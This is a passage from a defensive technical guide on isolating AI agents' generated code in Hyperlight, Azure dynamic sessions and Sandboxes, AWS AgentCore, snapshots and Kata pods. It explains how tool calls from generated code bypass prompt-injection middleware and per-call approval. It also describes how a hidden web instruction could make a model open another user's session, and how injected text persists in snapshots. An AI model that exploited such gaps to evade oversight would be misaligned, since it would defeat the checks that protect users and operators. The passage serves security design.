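The announcement promises a new virtual machine for every `execute_code` call. The package's own page, Microsoft's *agent-framework-hyperlight* (2026), describes a later beta version that instead keeps a warmed-up sandbox and restores its saved memory before each reuse. Variables from one program still don't reach the next, provided that the restore works properly. Files can persist, and Microsoft's *Hyperlight CodeAct* recommends them for data that must survive from one call to the next.

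### A host function at work

Suppose a developer has written `get_weather`, an ordinary Python function that contacts a paid weather service with a secret key, and has registered it with the package. A user asks whether Miami or Tokyo is warmer, and the model writes this program:

```python
for city in ["Miami", "Tokyo"]:
    report = call_tool("get_weather", city=city)
    print(city, report["temperature_c"])
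```

Hyperlight runs the program in the virtual machine until the program reaches `call_tool`. The guest passes the host the name `get_weather` and the city "Miami", and waits. The application then runs `get_weather` outside the virtual machine, where the function can read the key and contact the service, and returns the report to the guest. The generated code has neither the key nor a network connection. The loop repeats for Tokyo, and the model then receives the two printed lines and writes its answer.

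This is a good way to keep a secret from untrusted code. However, `get_weather` runs with all of the application's rights, including access to its files, network and credentials. The sandbox's settings limit which directories and websites the generated code may use, but they do not restrict host functions such as `get_weather`.

A poorly designed function can therefore undo the isolation. If the developer registers one that sends any query to the company's database, the generated code can delete a table without escaping from the virtual machine. Microsoft recommends narrow functions for sensitive resources. Hostile code can do far less with a function that returns a single order by its number and checks that the order belongs to the current user.

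By default, the package stops generated code after 30 seconds, but Microsoft notes that this limit cannot interrupt a host function that is already running. Developers have to build time limits into their host functions.

### Checks that generated code bypasses

Agent Framework lets a developer require human approval for a tool, such as one that sends email. When the model calls that tool directly, the user has to approve each message. If the tool is available only inside generated code, the user approves the whole program once, before it runs. A loop in that program could send one email or five hundred, and the user would have to read the code to find out how many. Microsoft advises developers to keep such tools outside CodeAct so that each call needs its own approval.

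Automatic checks have a larger gap. Agent Framework can run a developer's code, called middleware, around every ordinary tool call to log or block it. One such check is FIDES, which Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) introduced in May. It labels each piece of content as trusted or untrusted and as public or private, and carries the labels from one tool call to the next. For instance, it might stop an agent from emailing private data after the agent has read instructions in a stranger's support ticket.

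The package page warns that this does not work with CodeAct. Calls to host functions from generated code "bypass the agent's function middleware", so FIDES doesn't track labels or enforce its rules for those calls. Checking the `execute_code` call doesn't help, because that check covers the program as a whole, not the tools it calls. If a developer registers a tool with FIDES settings, the package logs a warning but still runs the code. Some unprotected tools don't trigger the warning.

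An example in Microsoft's documentation shows how easy this is to miss. The sample agent uses CodeAct with middleware that logs function calls. Going by the warning, the log would record one call to `execute_code` and none of the calls inside the program. The program's text would show which functions it could call, but not always which ones it did call or with what arguments.

The gap comes from CodeAct rather than Hyperlight, since Microsoft's *agent-framework-monty*, a package that runs CodeAct on a different sandbox, carries the same warning. Until Microsoft closes the gap, tools that depend on FIDES should remain ordinary tools outside CodeAct. For other tools, Microsoft tells developers to check permissions and destinations inside the host function, where generated code cannot bypass the checks.

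## Dynamic sessions: isolated environments handed out from a pool

Hyperlight's CodeAct package resets its virtual machine after every program, which suits an agent that only needs to do a short calculation, such as adding up orders. An agent that analyses a spreadsheet needs an environment that lasts across several requests. The user might upload a file, ask for a chart, then ask for the same chart without the weekends, and the file should still be there for the second request. Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions keep an environment running between such requests and delete it once the requests stop. In *Azure Container Apps dynamic sessions general availability, and more*, Chu (2024) announced that Python and custom container sessions were ready for production use and that dynamic sessions power Microsoft's own Copilot.

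### The path of one request

The developer first creates a session pool, an Azure resource that holds the settings for all of its sessions. These include the language or container image, the maximum number of sessions, and how long an unused session lasts. According to Microsoft, a session that Azure starts in advance is "pending" at first and joins the pool only when it is "ready".

The travel agent described earlier sends its chart program to the pool's management endpoint, a web address that applications use to reach every session in the pool. The request includes a token from Entra, Microsoft's login service, and the identity behind that token needs the Session Executor role on the pool. The program goes in the body of the request, and the session identifier goes in the address. The application chooses the identifier, which must be 4 to 128 characters long and can't contain certain punctuation.

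If no session with that identifier is running, Azure allocates a ready one and starts preparing a replacement. Microsoft says allocation takes milliseconds, which is plausible because the virtual machine and its software are already running. This time doesn't include running the program itself.

The program runs behind the session's Hyper-V boundary while the application waits. The reply contains whatever the program printed, including any error messages. The picture stays in the session's `/mnt/data` directory until the agent downloads it with a second request, which must have the same identifier as the first.

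Each request restarts the cooldown, the idle time after which Azure deletes the session. Only requests count, so a background process that is still working does not keep its session alive. This kind of session has no maximum lifetime setting, so one that gets a request every few minutes can apparently run indefinitely. A developer who wants an upper limit has to delete the session through the management endpoint.

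A user who comes back after lunch may get a different session without knowing it. The application sends the old identifier, Azure finds no running session and allocates an empty one, and the next program fails because the spreadsheet uploaded earlier is gone. The application should therefore keep its own copy of anything it uploads.

In mid-May 2026, Microsoft's *Use session pools in Azure Container Apps* and Microsoft's guide to code interpreter sessions gave these limits for the built-in interpreters:

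| | Limit |
|---|---|
| One run of a program | 220 seconds |
| Cooldown | 300 to 3,600 seconds |
| File upload | 128 MB |
| Allocated sessions in one pool | 600 |

The 220 seconds are enough to draw a chart but may be too few to run a large test suite. Jan-Kalis advertises "hundreds to thousands" of concurrent sessions, but because of the last limit, an application that needs thousands of built-in interpreters would have to spread them over several pools.

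### Built-in interpreters and custom containers

Microsoft offers built-in interpreters for Python and JavaScript (Node.js), as well as a Linux shell, and maintains the images for all three. Python sessions come with common data libraries such as NumPy and pandas. In a shell session, an agent can run any command, start servers and install packages, though downloading packages requires outbound network access, which is off by default.

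Agents can also reach Python and shell pools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for offering tools to agents. The developer enables this with one setting on the pool and gives the agent platform an address and an API key. That key needs as much protection as an Entra token, because anyone who has it can run code in the pool.

A custom container pool runs an image that the developer supplies. Microsoft's *Azure Container Apps custom container sessions* suggests it for languages the built-in interpreters don't support, and for whole applications such as a development environment for each user. The image must contain a web server. Azure forwards requests to that server, so the developer decides which commands a session accepts. Each container still gets its own Hyper-V sandbox.

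A developer who controls the image also has to maintain it. Azure caches the image when the developer creates or updates the pool, and later changes to the image do not reach the sessions automatically. If a library in the image has a security hole, the developer has to build a fixed image, give it a new tag and update the pool. The developer can also define health checks, and Azure then replaces sessions that fail them.

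For long jobs in custom containers, Azure can instead keep a session until the container's main program exits or a maximum lifetime runs out, even if the session receives no requests. A sample configuration in Microsoft's *Container Apps Session Pools* sets that maximum to 86,400 seconds (one day).

Azure can collect what a custom container prints and store it in Log Analytics, its log service, but built-in interpreters only return their output to the application. If the developer wants a record of which user ran what, the application has to keep it.

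Other Microsoft products now use dynamic sessions. In May 2026, InfoQ's *Azure Logic Apps Adds Sandboxed Code Interpreters to Agent Workflows* covered a public preview of code interpreters in Logic Apps, a service for connecting business systems. In InfoQ's example, a workflow receives a spreadsheet of sales figures, and an agent writes Python to find trends and draw charts. A dynamic session runs the code and returns the results to the workflow, so the person asking doesn't need to know Python. The company must first create a code interpreter session pool.

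### Two users with the same identifier

Hyper-V separates one session from another, but it can't separate two users if the application sends them to the same session. The published code for the travel agent is harmless in a demonstration with one user, but with more users this could easily happen. Every chart request uses the fixed identifier `chart-session-1`, and the agent always downloads a picture called `chart.png`.

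Suppose a developer puts that code into a public website, and Ana and Ben ask for charts a second apart. Azure runs both programs in the same session. If Ben's program saves its chart before the agent has downloaded Ana's, Ben's file overwrites hers, and Ana gets a chart of Ben's trip.

Ben could also exploit the mistake on purpose. He could get whatever Ana had uploaded by asking the agent to print every file in `/mnt/data`, which sounds like an ordinary request. Or he could leave a process running that reads Ana's data from the session's memory or files as it arrives. His code never leaves the virtual machine, so neither attack counts as an escape. Microsoft warns that users of a session can reach everything in it, including files and environment variables.

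Azure cannot detect the mistake, because requests for Ana and requests for Ben both carry the application's token, and a valid token can open any session in the pool. The application therefore has to create the session identifiers, check them and keep them secret.

The application should create session identifiers on its own server, with a different one for each user or conversation. Microsoft's advice is inconsistent. It suggests using a user ID or conversation ID, but also recommends cryptographic methods that produce unpredictable values. Unpredictable values are safer, since user IDs often appear in links and emails. The application can generate a random identifier and store it with the user's account.

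Unpredictable identifiers don't remove the need to check who owns them. If the browser sends a conversation number and the application uses it as the session identifier without checking, Ben only needs Ana's number to get into her session. Before every request, the application should look up the logged-in user and use only an identifier that belongs to that user. It also shouldn't let the model choose the identifier. If the identifier is one of the arguments the model fills in when it runs code, an instruction hidden in a web page could cause the model to enter another user's identifier.

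Microsoft advises developers not to expose session identifiers in web addresses or logs, yet its own interface requires the identifier in the address of each request. HTTPS encrypts the address on its way to Azure, but the application's own monitoring tools may record it in full, so the developer should configure those tools to remove the identifier.

A leaked identifier is of little use without a token or an application that forwards the request. A stolen token is much worse because the management endpoint can list every session in the pool, so the thief may not need to guess identifiers. Azure grants the Session Executor role on individual pools, so a company with a few large customers can limit the damage by giving each customer a separate pool and identity.

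The application must also decide how much work should share an identifier. With one identifier per user, a malicious file from one conversation can affect the next if the session is still running, which using one per conversation avoids. Using one per program comes closest to Hyperlight's isolation, but the application must then upload the files again for each program, and the billing rules make this option expensive.

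### How many sessions must stand ready

For built-in interpreters, Microsoft decides how many ready sessions to keep. For custom containers, the developer sets the number.

Suppose users need 10 new sessions a second and Azure takes 5 seconds to prepare a replacement. Users will take 10 × 5 = 50 sessions before the first replacement is ready, so the pool must start with about 50. The same calculation gives Lambda's number of spare microVMs.

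A pool of 30 would be empty after 3 seconds. If Azure starts one replacement for each session it hands out, every later user will wait about 2 seconds, because Azure will have started preparing that user's session only 3 seconds earlier. The wait will stay at about 2 seconds for as long as demand stays at that level.

Fifty ready sessions are enough only if users arrive at regular intervals. If they arrive independently, there will be 60 requests in some 5-second periods and 40 in others. About 70 ready sessions would then be enough for 99 in 100 users to get one without waiting, but more would be needed during a rush at nine in the morning.

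The preparation time depends on the image, so developers have to measure it. Azure reports how many sessions in a custom pool are being created, ready or in use. If an average of 80 are being created and users take 10 a second, each session takes about 8 seconds to prepare, and the pool should hold at least 80. Developers can also track the lowest number of ready sessions in each minute, since a zero means new users probably had to wait.

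Sessions that users have finished with can outnumber the ready ones. Suppose 10 users arrive each second, and each runs one 10-second program and leaves. Even with the shortest cooldown, 300 seconds, Azure keeps each session for about five minutes, so more than 3,000 exist at once. If the application stops each session as soon as it has collected the results, only a little over 100 do. A built-in pool, which can hold 600 sessions, could not handle this demand unless the application deleted each session within a minute of its start.

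### Who pays for the waiting sessions

Microsoft pays for the ready sessions in a built-in pool. The customer pays from when Azure allocates a session until it deallocates it, and Microsoft bills that time in one-hour increments. A session that runs a 10-second program therefore seems to cost as much as one that serves a user for 50 minutes, so reusing a session for a whole conversation is cheaper than allocating a separate one for every program.

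For custom containers, the customer instead pays for E16 instances, which are virtual machines with 16 processor cores. The number of instances depends on both active and ready sessions. In one of Microsoft's examples, each session gets a quarter of a core. At that size, the 50 ready sessions would take up 12.5 cores, most of one instance, and the customer would pay for that instance all night even if nobody used the service.

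The 3,000 sessions waiting for their cooldown to end would cost far more. They would occupy 750 cores, or about 47 instances. If the application stopped each session promptly, that would fall to roughly 25 cores. A developer would therefore save more money by stopping finished sessions promptly than by reducing the number of ready ones.

### How Amazon's sessions differ

Amazon Bedrock AgentCore, a group of AWS services for running agents, offers two kinds of per-session isolation. Its Code Interpreter runs only the code an agent sends it, as Azure's built-in interpreters do. Its Runtime runs the entire agent in a separate microVM for each session. Most of the Amazon figures below come from AWS's *Quotas for Amazon Bedrock AgentCore*, as of late September 2026, and the Azure figures are those from May.

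| | Azure built-in interpreter | AgentCore Code Interpreter | AgentCore Runtime |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the virtual machine | generated code | generated code | the whole agent |
| Source of the identifier | the application | AWS | the application, or AWS if it sends none |
| End of the virtual machine | after 5 to 60 minutes without requests | after a fixed time, 15 minutes by default and 8 hours at most | by default, after 15 minutes idle or 8 hours in total |
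| Longest request that waits for an answer | 220 seconds | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Sessions at once | 600 per pool | 1,000 per account | 2,500 or 5,000 per account, depending on the region |
| Files afterwards | deleted | deleted | deleted, unless the developer adds storage of up to 1 GB |

AWS will raise its limits on the number of sessions if a customer asks. Both of its services can also run background jobs for up to 8 hours.

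The Code Interpreter has no cooldown. According to AWS's *StartCodeInterpreterSession*, a session ends when its time is up "regardless of ongoing activity". A user whose analysis runs past the default 15 minutes would lose the files, whereas Azure would keep the session as long as questions kept coming. One security benefit of the fixed limit is that malicious code can't stay in a session indefinitely.

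A Runtime session can outlast its virtual machine. AWS's *Use isolated sessions for agents* explains that if the microVM has ended, the next request with the same identifier gets a new microVM. The agent loses whatever it had in memory, and files survive only if the developer has added session storage.

Runtime keeps users apart, but it doesn't separate an agent from the code it writes. In the travel example, the agent runs outside the session and holds the token, while the chart program runs inside without it. If a Runtime agent ran the chart program in its own microVM, the program could obtain the agent's AWS credentials. AWS's *Security best practices for AgentCore Runtime* warns that any code in the microVM can read them from a built-in metadata service. An agent on Runtime should send generated code to a separate environment, such as a Code Interpreter session, and give that environment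 as few permissions as possible.

Amazon has much the same identifier problem. The Code Interpreter generates its own identifiers, so a developer can't write a fixed one into the code by mistake, but the application still has to keep track of which session belongs to which user. Runtime accepts an identifier from the application and requires at least 33 characters. A long identifier can still be easy to guess, and one of AWS's own examples is a user number followed by a conversation number.

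According to AWS's *Security model and permissions for Runtime Instances*, AWS checks the format of a Runtime identifier but not its owner. If one application identity serves many users, the application has to prevent one user from entering another's session. For high-security services, AWS recommends a separate identity for each user or group of users. However, AWS grants permission for a whole runtime, not for individual sessions, so separate identities seem to give full protection only if each group also has its own runtime.

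In August 2026, AWS added a second form of Runtime for agents that need more than the 8-hour microVM offers, according to InfoQ's *Multi Agent Collaboration Gets Persistent Compute in Bedrock AgentCore* (2026). Each session is a whole virtual machine from EC2, Amazon's general computing service, in the customer's own account. It can last up to 14 days and run up to 20 agents. The agents share files and can read one another's credentials, so AWS tells customers to put agents in the same session only if they trust all of them. *Amazon launches runtime instances for Bedrock agents* (Tarre, 2026) reports that customers can also stop an idle session and restart it later. On Azure, pausing an environment and resuming it later requires Azure Sandboxes instead of dynamic sessions.

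## Sandboxes that can be paused, saved and copied

Suppose a developer asks an agent to fix a bug in a web shop. The agent copies the project into a sandbox, installs a few hundred packages, starts a database, loads test data and edits four files. It then finds two possible fixes and asks the developer to choose, but the developer is in meetings for the next three hours.

By now the sandbox contains work that exists nowhere else. The packages and half-edited files are on its disk, and the running database and web server are in its memory. A dynamic session with Azure's built-in interpreters would lose all of this after at most an hour without requests. Keeping the sandbox running for three hours preserves everything, but the developer pays for an idle machine. Starting again takes time, and the agent may not set things up the same way.

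A snapshot is a saved copy of a sandbox's disk, and often its memory, so the sandbox can stop and continue later. E2B suggests that an agent can also take a snapshot before a risky step and go back to it if the step fails, or start several sandboxes from one snapshot and try a different approach in each. The agent in the web shop could test both fixes this second way while it waits.

Some products save only the disk. Cloudflare's *Containers Changelog* describes snapshots of this kind, which were in public beta. They keep installed packages and edited files, but the agent has to restart any database or web server it was running. That is fine for most programming projects, but worse for a data analysis that took twenty minutes to load a table into memory, because the agent has to load it again.

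### How a virtual machine stops and resumes

To save a running microVM, the virtual machine monitor (VMM) and the host do the following:

1. The VMM stops the virtual processors, so the guest can't change one part of its memory while the VMM is copying another.
2. The VMM saves the processors' registers and the state of the virtual devices, such as how far the disk has got through its queue of requests.
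3. The VMM writes the guest's memory to a file.
4. The host saves the disk as it was when the processors stopped.

According to *snapshots and forks*, the documentation of a small sandbox project called PandaStack, taking a snapshot produces one file for memory, one for the processors and devices, and one for the disk.

The saved memory and disk have to come from the same moment. The guest kernel keeps recently written data in memory for a while, along with a record of which parts of the disk are free. If the host restored that memory with a disk from an hour later, the kernel might write new data over files created during that hour.

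To resume, the host starts a new VMM process, which loads the saved registers and device state and starts the virtual processors. The host can load memory from the file as the guest uses it, rather than reading the whole file first. When the guest uses a page that the host hasn't loaded yet, the missing entry in the second address table causes a VM exit. The host reads the page from the file and adds the entry, and the guest repeats the instruction that failed.

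When the guest resumes, its programs continue from the next instruction, because it never shut down and doesn't need to boot. However, the servers they were connected to have probably closed those connections, and the guest's clock may be wrong until something corrects it.

*Restoring Uniqueness in MicroVM Snapshots* (Brooker, Graf and colleagues, 2021) reports that Firecracker can restore a snapshot in as little as 4 milliseconds. In Lambda, booting a new microVM took about 200 milliseconds, and loading and preparing the customer's code could take from 20 milliseconds to a minute. Restoring a snapshot taken after those steps avoids repeating them.

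The 4 milliseconds can't include loading a large amount of memory. To read 2 GB in that time, the host would need a disk that delivers 500 GB per second. The host instead loads each page when the guest first uses it, so the first command after a restore may be slow even though the sandbox is "running".

### A thousand copies in 52 gigabytes

A host can restore the same snapshot many times without making a full copy of the memory for each sandbox. With copy-on-write, all the sandboxes read the same pages, and a sandbox gets its own copy of a page only when it first writes to that page.

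*Aquifer* (2026), a paper on storing microVM snapshots, explains how an earlier system, FaaSnap, uses ordinary Linux features to start multiple sandboxes from one snapshot. FaaSnap opens the memory file read-only but maps it into each guest as writable memory. When a guest writes to a page, the host's kernel copies that page and gives the guest the copy. The original file doesn't change, so the next sandbox starts from the same state.

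Suppose a host starts 1,000 sandboxes from a 2 GB memory image, and each sandbox changes 50 MB:

- With copy-on-write, they need 2 GB + 1,000 × 50 MB = 52 GB.
- With full copies, they need 1,000 × 2 GB = 2,000 GB.

This is the best case, because the sandboxes can share memory only if they run on the same server. If they were spread over 20 servers, they would need 20 copies of the image, which would bring the total to 90 GB. The host also copies whole pages, normally 4 KiB each, so a program that changes one byte in each of 12,800 pages uses up its 50 MB.

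The total also grows as the agents work. If each of the thousand sandboxes installs packages and runs tests until it has changed 1 GB of memory, together they need 1,002 GB, and an operator who bought only enough memory for the first few seconds would run out.

According to *Aquifer*, a restored microVM writes to almost every page it touches. The saving therefore comes mainly from pages the sandboxes never use, rather than from data they all read. Python, for example, usually keeps a counter next to each object and updates it even when the program only reads the object. So a thousand Python sandboxes that each read through the same large table will soon have a thousand copies of most of it.

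Sharing pages also creates a security risk, because one guest may be able to work out from timing which shared pages another has used. This risk matters more when a provider restores different customers' sandboxes from one common image than when all the copies belong to one customer.

### Copies that choose the same random numbers

Every copy starts with the same memory, including values that should be unique. Many programs get a random seed from the kernel once, when they start, and calculate a series of numbers from it. If the snapshot contains such a program, every copy calculates the same series.

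Suppose the web shop's server gives each order a random number, and the agent takes its snapshot while the server is running. It then starts 100 copies, which all send test orders to one shared database. The first order from every copy has the same number, so 99 of them either fail or overwrite an earlier order. Brooker and colleagues describe similar trouble with the random tokens that services use to recognise repeated requests. If two copies send different orders with the same token, the service may treat the second as a repeat and ignore it. Programs also wait for a random time before retrying a failed request, so copies with the same seed may all retry at once.

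The damage is worst in cryptography. Common encryption methods such as AES-GCM combine each message with a stream of bits that they calculate from a secret key and a starting value. The starting value has to be different for every message. If two copies encrypt messages P₁ and P₂ with the same key and the same starting value, they get the same stream K:

C₁ = P₁ ⊕ K and C₂ = P₂ ⊕ K, so C₁ ⊕ C₂ = P₁ ⊕ P₂

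Here ⊕ compares two strings of bits and gives a 1 wherever they differ. Anyone who intercepts both encrypted messages can remove K without knowing the key, and if they can guess one message, they can read the other. The US standard that Brooker and colleagues quote allows at most a 1 in 2³² chance (about one in four billion) of such a repeat, but a repeat may be close to certain for two copies of the same running program.

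Open connections cause the same problem. Each copy acts as if it were the only client, so the server receives conflicting packets on a connection meant for one client. If the connection uses TLS, the encryption behind secure websites, the copies may encrypt different data with the same key and starting value.

The copies share passwords and access keys too. Tensorlake, another company that sells sandboxes, documents that secrets "come from the snapshot and cannot be changed" when a customer restores a memory snapshot. A developer who plans to give each copy to a different user should therefore take the snapshot before adding any user's key.

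### How programs can find out that they are copies

The host can easily give the guest kernel fresh randomness after a restore, but a program that already has a seed will keep using it unless it detects that it needs a new one. Brooker and colleagues at Amazon Web Services proposed two ways to signal this and compared them with an existing method from Microsoft.

Their first proposal is a setting called `MADV_WIPEONSUSPEND`, which tells the kernel to erase a page of memory whenever the virtual machine is suspended. A program stores a marker in that page and checks it before producing a random number. If the marker is gone, the program gets a new seed. Programs can also use the setting to erase secret keys before they reach the snapshot file.

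Microsoft's VmGenId, introduced with Windows Server 2012, is a 128-bit random number that the hypervisor gives to the guest. It changes when someone restores or copies the virtual machine, and Windows' own cryptography functions check it. The second proposal, SysGenId, does a similar job on Linux with a counter that goes up after each restore. Programs can confirm that they have seen the change, so a cloud service can wait for all of them before it sends any work, but one slow program then delays the whole restore.

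None of this takes much time. In the paper's tests, getting a new seed from the kernel took 11 microseconds, and checking a marker page did not measurably slow a widely used random number generator.

A program can still go wrong if it picks a random value before the snapshot and uses it afterwards. For example, if a web server has chosen an order number but not yet saved the order, every copy will save an order with that number, even if each has a good new seed. Lambda can avoid this by stopping a microVM between requests, as long as the customer's code doesn't keep random values from one request to the next. A sandbox running a database, a web server and an agent's half-finished script has no similarly convenient time to stop.

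The easiest precaution is to take the snapshot early, after installing packages but before starting servers or creating keys. A developer who needs programs already running in the snapshot can restart the ones that depend on random numbers after each copy is made. Python's `random` module, for instance, normally takes its seed when a program loads it, so a process that loaded it before the snapshot will produce the same numbers in every copy. Python's `secrets` module gets random data from the kernel on each call, which is safe if the kernel received fresh randomness after the copy was made.

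### What a hostile program leaves behind

Saving a sandbox also saves any malware that deleting it would have removed. Suppose one of the few hundred packages in the web shop contains hostile code that starts a background process and waits. A memory snapshot preserves that process, which continues running after every restore. If the agent starts 1,000 copies of the sandbox, each one runs the malware. A disk-only snapshot doesn't keep the process, but it does keep any start-up script or library that was modified to launch it again.

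The hostile part can be text rather than a program. An agent might follow an instruction hidden in a web page and add a line to the project's notes. The agent reads those notes when it resumes a week later, and by then nobody remembers where the line came from.

E2B recommends taking a snapshot before running untrusted code, so that the developer can restore it later. This works only if the snapshot is older than the hostile code, which may have arrived days before anyone noticed. Restoring the snapshot also doesn't undo anything outside the sandbox. If the code has already sent out a customer list or a password, the developer still has to deal with the leak and replace the password.

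Snapshots also go out of date. A memory snapshot contains the kernel and programs that were running when it was taken, along with any defects they had. Updating the image that new sandboxes start from doesn't fix those defects in existing snapshots.

It is safer to build a base snapshot from trusted software before any agent has used it, start each task from that snapshot and rebuild the snapshot regularly. The developer can then keep each task's results, such as a patch that someone can read, and delete the rest. If a task needs its old memory, the developer can at least make sure that only the same user and task can resume from it.

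### Azure Sandboxes in detail

Microsoft introduced Azure Sandboxes as a preview at its Build conference in 2026. They were generally available by October 2026, when InfoQ published *Container Apps Express Reaches GA on a Newly Generally Available Sandbox Layer*. Several of Microsoft's own products run on the same infrastructure, including the cloud sandboxes in GitHub Copilot, according to the company's *What's new in Azure Container Apps at Ignite'26*.

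A developer first creates a sandbox group in one Azure region. The group can contain thousands of sandboxes, which share its network, quota and managed identity, the account Azure gives software to access other Azure services. Snapshots, disk images and storage volumes also belong to the group. A company that serves several customers should consider a separate group for each one, because customers in the same group share an identity and stored snapshots even though their virtual machines are separate.

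Each sandbox starts from a disk image or a snapshot. Azure makes the disk image from an ordinary container image, so developers can use their existing container images. During the preview, Microsoft offered sizes from a quarter of a processor core with 0.5 GB of memory to two cores with 4 GB.

The main difference from a dynamic session is that the application controls a particular machine. The application creates a sandbox and can then run commands in it, copy files, open network ports, and stop, resume or delete it. A user who comes back later gets the same machine with the same files. But the application has to record which sandbox belongs to which user and delete the ones that nobody needs.

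### Stopping, resuming and storing files

A sandbox is either running or stopped, and Microsoft doesn't charge for computing while it is stopped. The preview had eight states, including "suspended", "idle" and "stopped", so older instructions and scripts may not match the current product.

Developers can stop a sandbox themselves or let Azure suspend it after a period without use. In the preview, automatic suspension had a memory mode, which saved memory and disk, and a disk mode, which saved only the disk. A July version of Microsoft's *Sandbox lifecycle* gives an example of automatic suspension that uses memory mode with a 60-second timeout. After a manual stop, it guarantees only that the disk is kept. The current overview, however, shows a stopped sandbox with its memory saved. Developers who depend on running processes should test what survives each kind of stop.

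A sandbox can also wake when a web request arrives at one of its open ports. This suits a preview website that people visit only occasionally. Incoming access is off by default, and the developer can require visitors to log in. Without a login requirement, anyone who finds the address can wake the sandbox and run up the bill.

Azure offers two kinds of volume for files that need to outlast a sandbox or move between sandboxes. Several sandboxes can use an Azure Blob volume at the same time, for example to share uploads and results. A Data Disk is faster and suits databases, but only one sandbox can use it at a time. Shared volumes need care because a hostile program in one sandbox can leave a file there for the others to open.

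Azure can also put secrets into a sandbox as environment variables when the sandbox boots. A memory snapshot includes everything in memory, so it would presumably include these secrets, and so would each copy. A key that the agent needs only for outside services can stay in Azure's egress proxy instead.

### Snapshots on Azure

Microsoft's *Capture and restore snapshots* recommends taking a snapshot after installing packages, copying a code repository or loading a model. In its example, a developer writes a file in one sandbox, takes a snapshot, uses it to create a second sandbox and finds the same file there. Deleting the snapshot doesn't affect sandboxes already started from it. The snapshot still depends on the original sandbox's disk image, so deleting old images may not be safe. The July version of the guide gives no advice about random seeds, keys or open connections.

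Microsoft claims that Azure Sandboxes start and resume in less than a second. However, the Python example in the July guide waits 15 seconds after creating a sandbox from a snapshot before it reads the file, and the guide warns that a restore needs "a short warm-up". The 15-second wait is probably a generous margin rather than a measurement, but it suggests that an application should check whether a restored sandbox is ready. Independent timings are better evidence of the actual delay.

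A much larger claim, that Azure Container Instances started 10,000 sandboxes in about two seconds, is best treated as unconfirmed. Microsoft didn't include it in its Ignite post, where it promised only that one group can grow to thousands of sandboxes at once. Azure Container Instances is also a different service from Azure Sandboxes. Even if the figure is right, a rate of about 5,000 starts per second doesn't show how long one sandbox takes to start. That time would depend on whether the virtual machines were already running in a pool, and on whether "started" meant that they could run a command.

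### Other ways to keep an agent's work

Microsoft also sells this kind of environment as part of Foundry, its platform for building agents. With Foundry hosted agents, the developer supplies the agent, and Foundry creates and manages a separate sandbox for each session. Microsoft (2026) explained in April that Foundry releases the computing power when nobody is using the session but keeps the disk. Microsoft mentions files and disk state but not memory, so an agent should save anything important to a file. Using hosted agents is simpler than managing Azure Sandboxes directly, but gives the developer less control. As on Amazon's AgentCore Runtime, generated code running in the same sandbox as the agent may also be able to use the agent's identity.

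Amazon added a closer equivalent of Azure Sandboxes, Lambda MicroVMs, in June 2026. These are Firecracker virtual machines that a developer builds from a container recipe and gives to individual users or jobs. Each machine has its own web address. AWS (2026) says they keep their state and can be suspended and resumed for up to 8 hours. That is long enough if the developer is in meetings for three hours, but not if they answer the next morning.

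Sprites, from the hosting company Fly.io, are meant to last much longer. Each Sprite is a Linux virtual machine that has a permanent disk and sleeps when idle. The user can return the disk to an earlier checkpoint. This suits an agent that works on one project for weeks, because the agent installs its tools only once. Malware can also stay on the disk for weeks, so it is worth returning to a clean checkpoint from time to time, even when nothing seems wrong.

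## Kata Containers: a virtual machine around each Kubernetes pod

A company that already runs its software on Kubernetes may not want to send its agents' code to a separate service, because it has a cluster with spare capacity and people who know how to operate it. The easiest option is to run the code in an ordinary pod, but the code then shares a kernel with every other pod on the same node (a machine in the cluster).

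Microsoft's *Release Notes* (2026) for April describe a defect in the Linux kernel's encryption code that let even an unprivileged program in a pod become root on the node. Microsoft released protected node images, but existing nodes stayed vulnerable until their operators upgraded them or applied a workaround.

In a Kata pod, the same attack would give the program control of the guest kernel, but not of the node.

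### From a specification to a running program

A developer who wants to run an agent's Python program in a Kata pod on AKS, Microsoft's Kubernetes service, writes a specification like this one:

```yaml
apiVersion: v1
kind: Pod
metadata:
  name: chart-job
spec:
  runtimeClassName: kata-vm-isolation
  containers:
  - name: python
    image: python:3.12
    resources:
      limits:
        memory: 2Gi
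        cpu: "2.5"
```

Without the `runtimeClassName` line, this would be an ordinary pod. With it, the pod starts as follows:

1. Kubernetes looks up the runtime class. On AKS, the class contains a rule that restricts the pod to nodes that can run Kata, and a figure for the extra memory the pod needs. Kubernetes picks a node with enough room.
2. On that node, a program called the kubelet passes the pod to containerd, the software that manages containers. For an ordinary pod, containerd would start a small helper program called a shim. For this runtime class it starts the Kata shim.
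3. The Kata shim tells the virtual machine monitor (VMM) to create a virtual machine. AKS uses Cloud Hypervisor for this. The machine boots its own Linux kernel and starts the Kata agent, which is a program for managing containers and has nothing to do with AI.
4. The Kata agent creates the pod's containers inside the virtual machine, using the guest kernel's namespaces and cgroups. The Python program now runs in a normal container, with a virtual machine around it.
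5. When someone deletes the pod, the Kata shim shuts down the virtual machine and returns its memory and processors to the node.

Other Kata installations may use a different VMM. Kata Containers comes with QEMU, Cloud Hypervisor and Firecracker, and Red Hat uses QEMU in its version. The amount of device code between the guest and the host depends on the VMM, so a buyer can't judge it from the name "Kata" alone.

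The guest also needs files from the node. AKS downloads container images on the node, outside the virtual machine, and virtiofsd, a program running on the node, shares files with the guest. When a program in the guest opens a shared file, the guest kernel sends a request to virtiofsd, which opens the file on the node and returns the data.

This is convenient but exposes the host's file handling to a hostile guest. Firecracker's designers avoided that risk by offering only a virtual disk.

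### One kernel for the whole pod

All the containers in a Kata pod run in one virtual machine and use the same guest kernel. Cloudfleet, which sells managed Kubernetes, notes in its *Kata Containers* documentation that the containers also share the pod's network and volumes.

Kata isolates containers within the same pod no more strongly than ordinary containers are isolated, because they share a guest kernel. For example, a developer might put an agent in one container and the code it writes in another container of the same pod to share files easily. The agent's container holds the key to a paid language model. If the generated code exploits a defect in the guest kernel, it controls both containers and can take the key without leaving the virtual machine.

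Generated code should therefore run in its own pod, with a separate pod for each user. The agent can run in another pod and send programs over the network, much as the travel agent sends its chart program to a dynamic session.

Agent Sandbox's *Enabling Kata Containers on AKS* suggests checking that a pod has its own kernel by running `uname -r` in the pod and comparing the kernel version it prints with the node's. If someone forgets the `runtimeClassName` line, Kubernetes runs the pod as an ordinary container and the program works as usual, so the mistake may go unnoticed. A misspelled class name is less dangerous because Kubernetes won't run the pod at all.

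### A virtual machine inside a virtual machine

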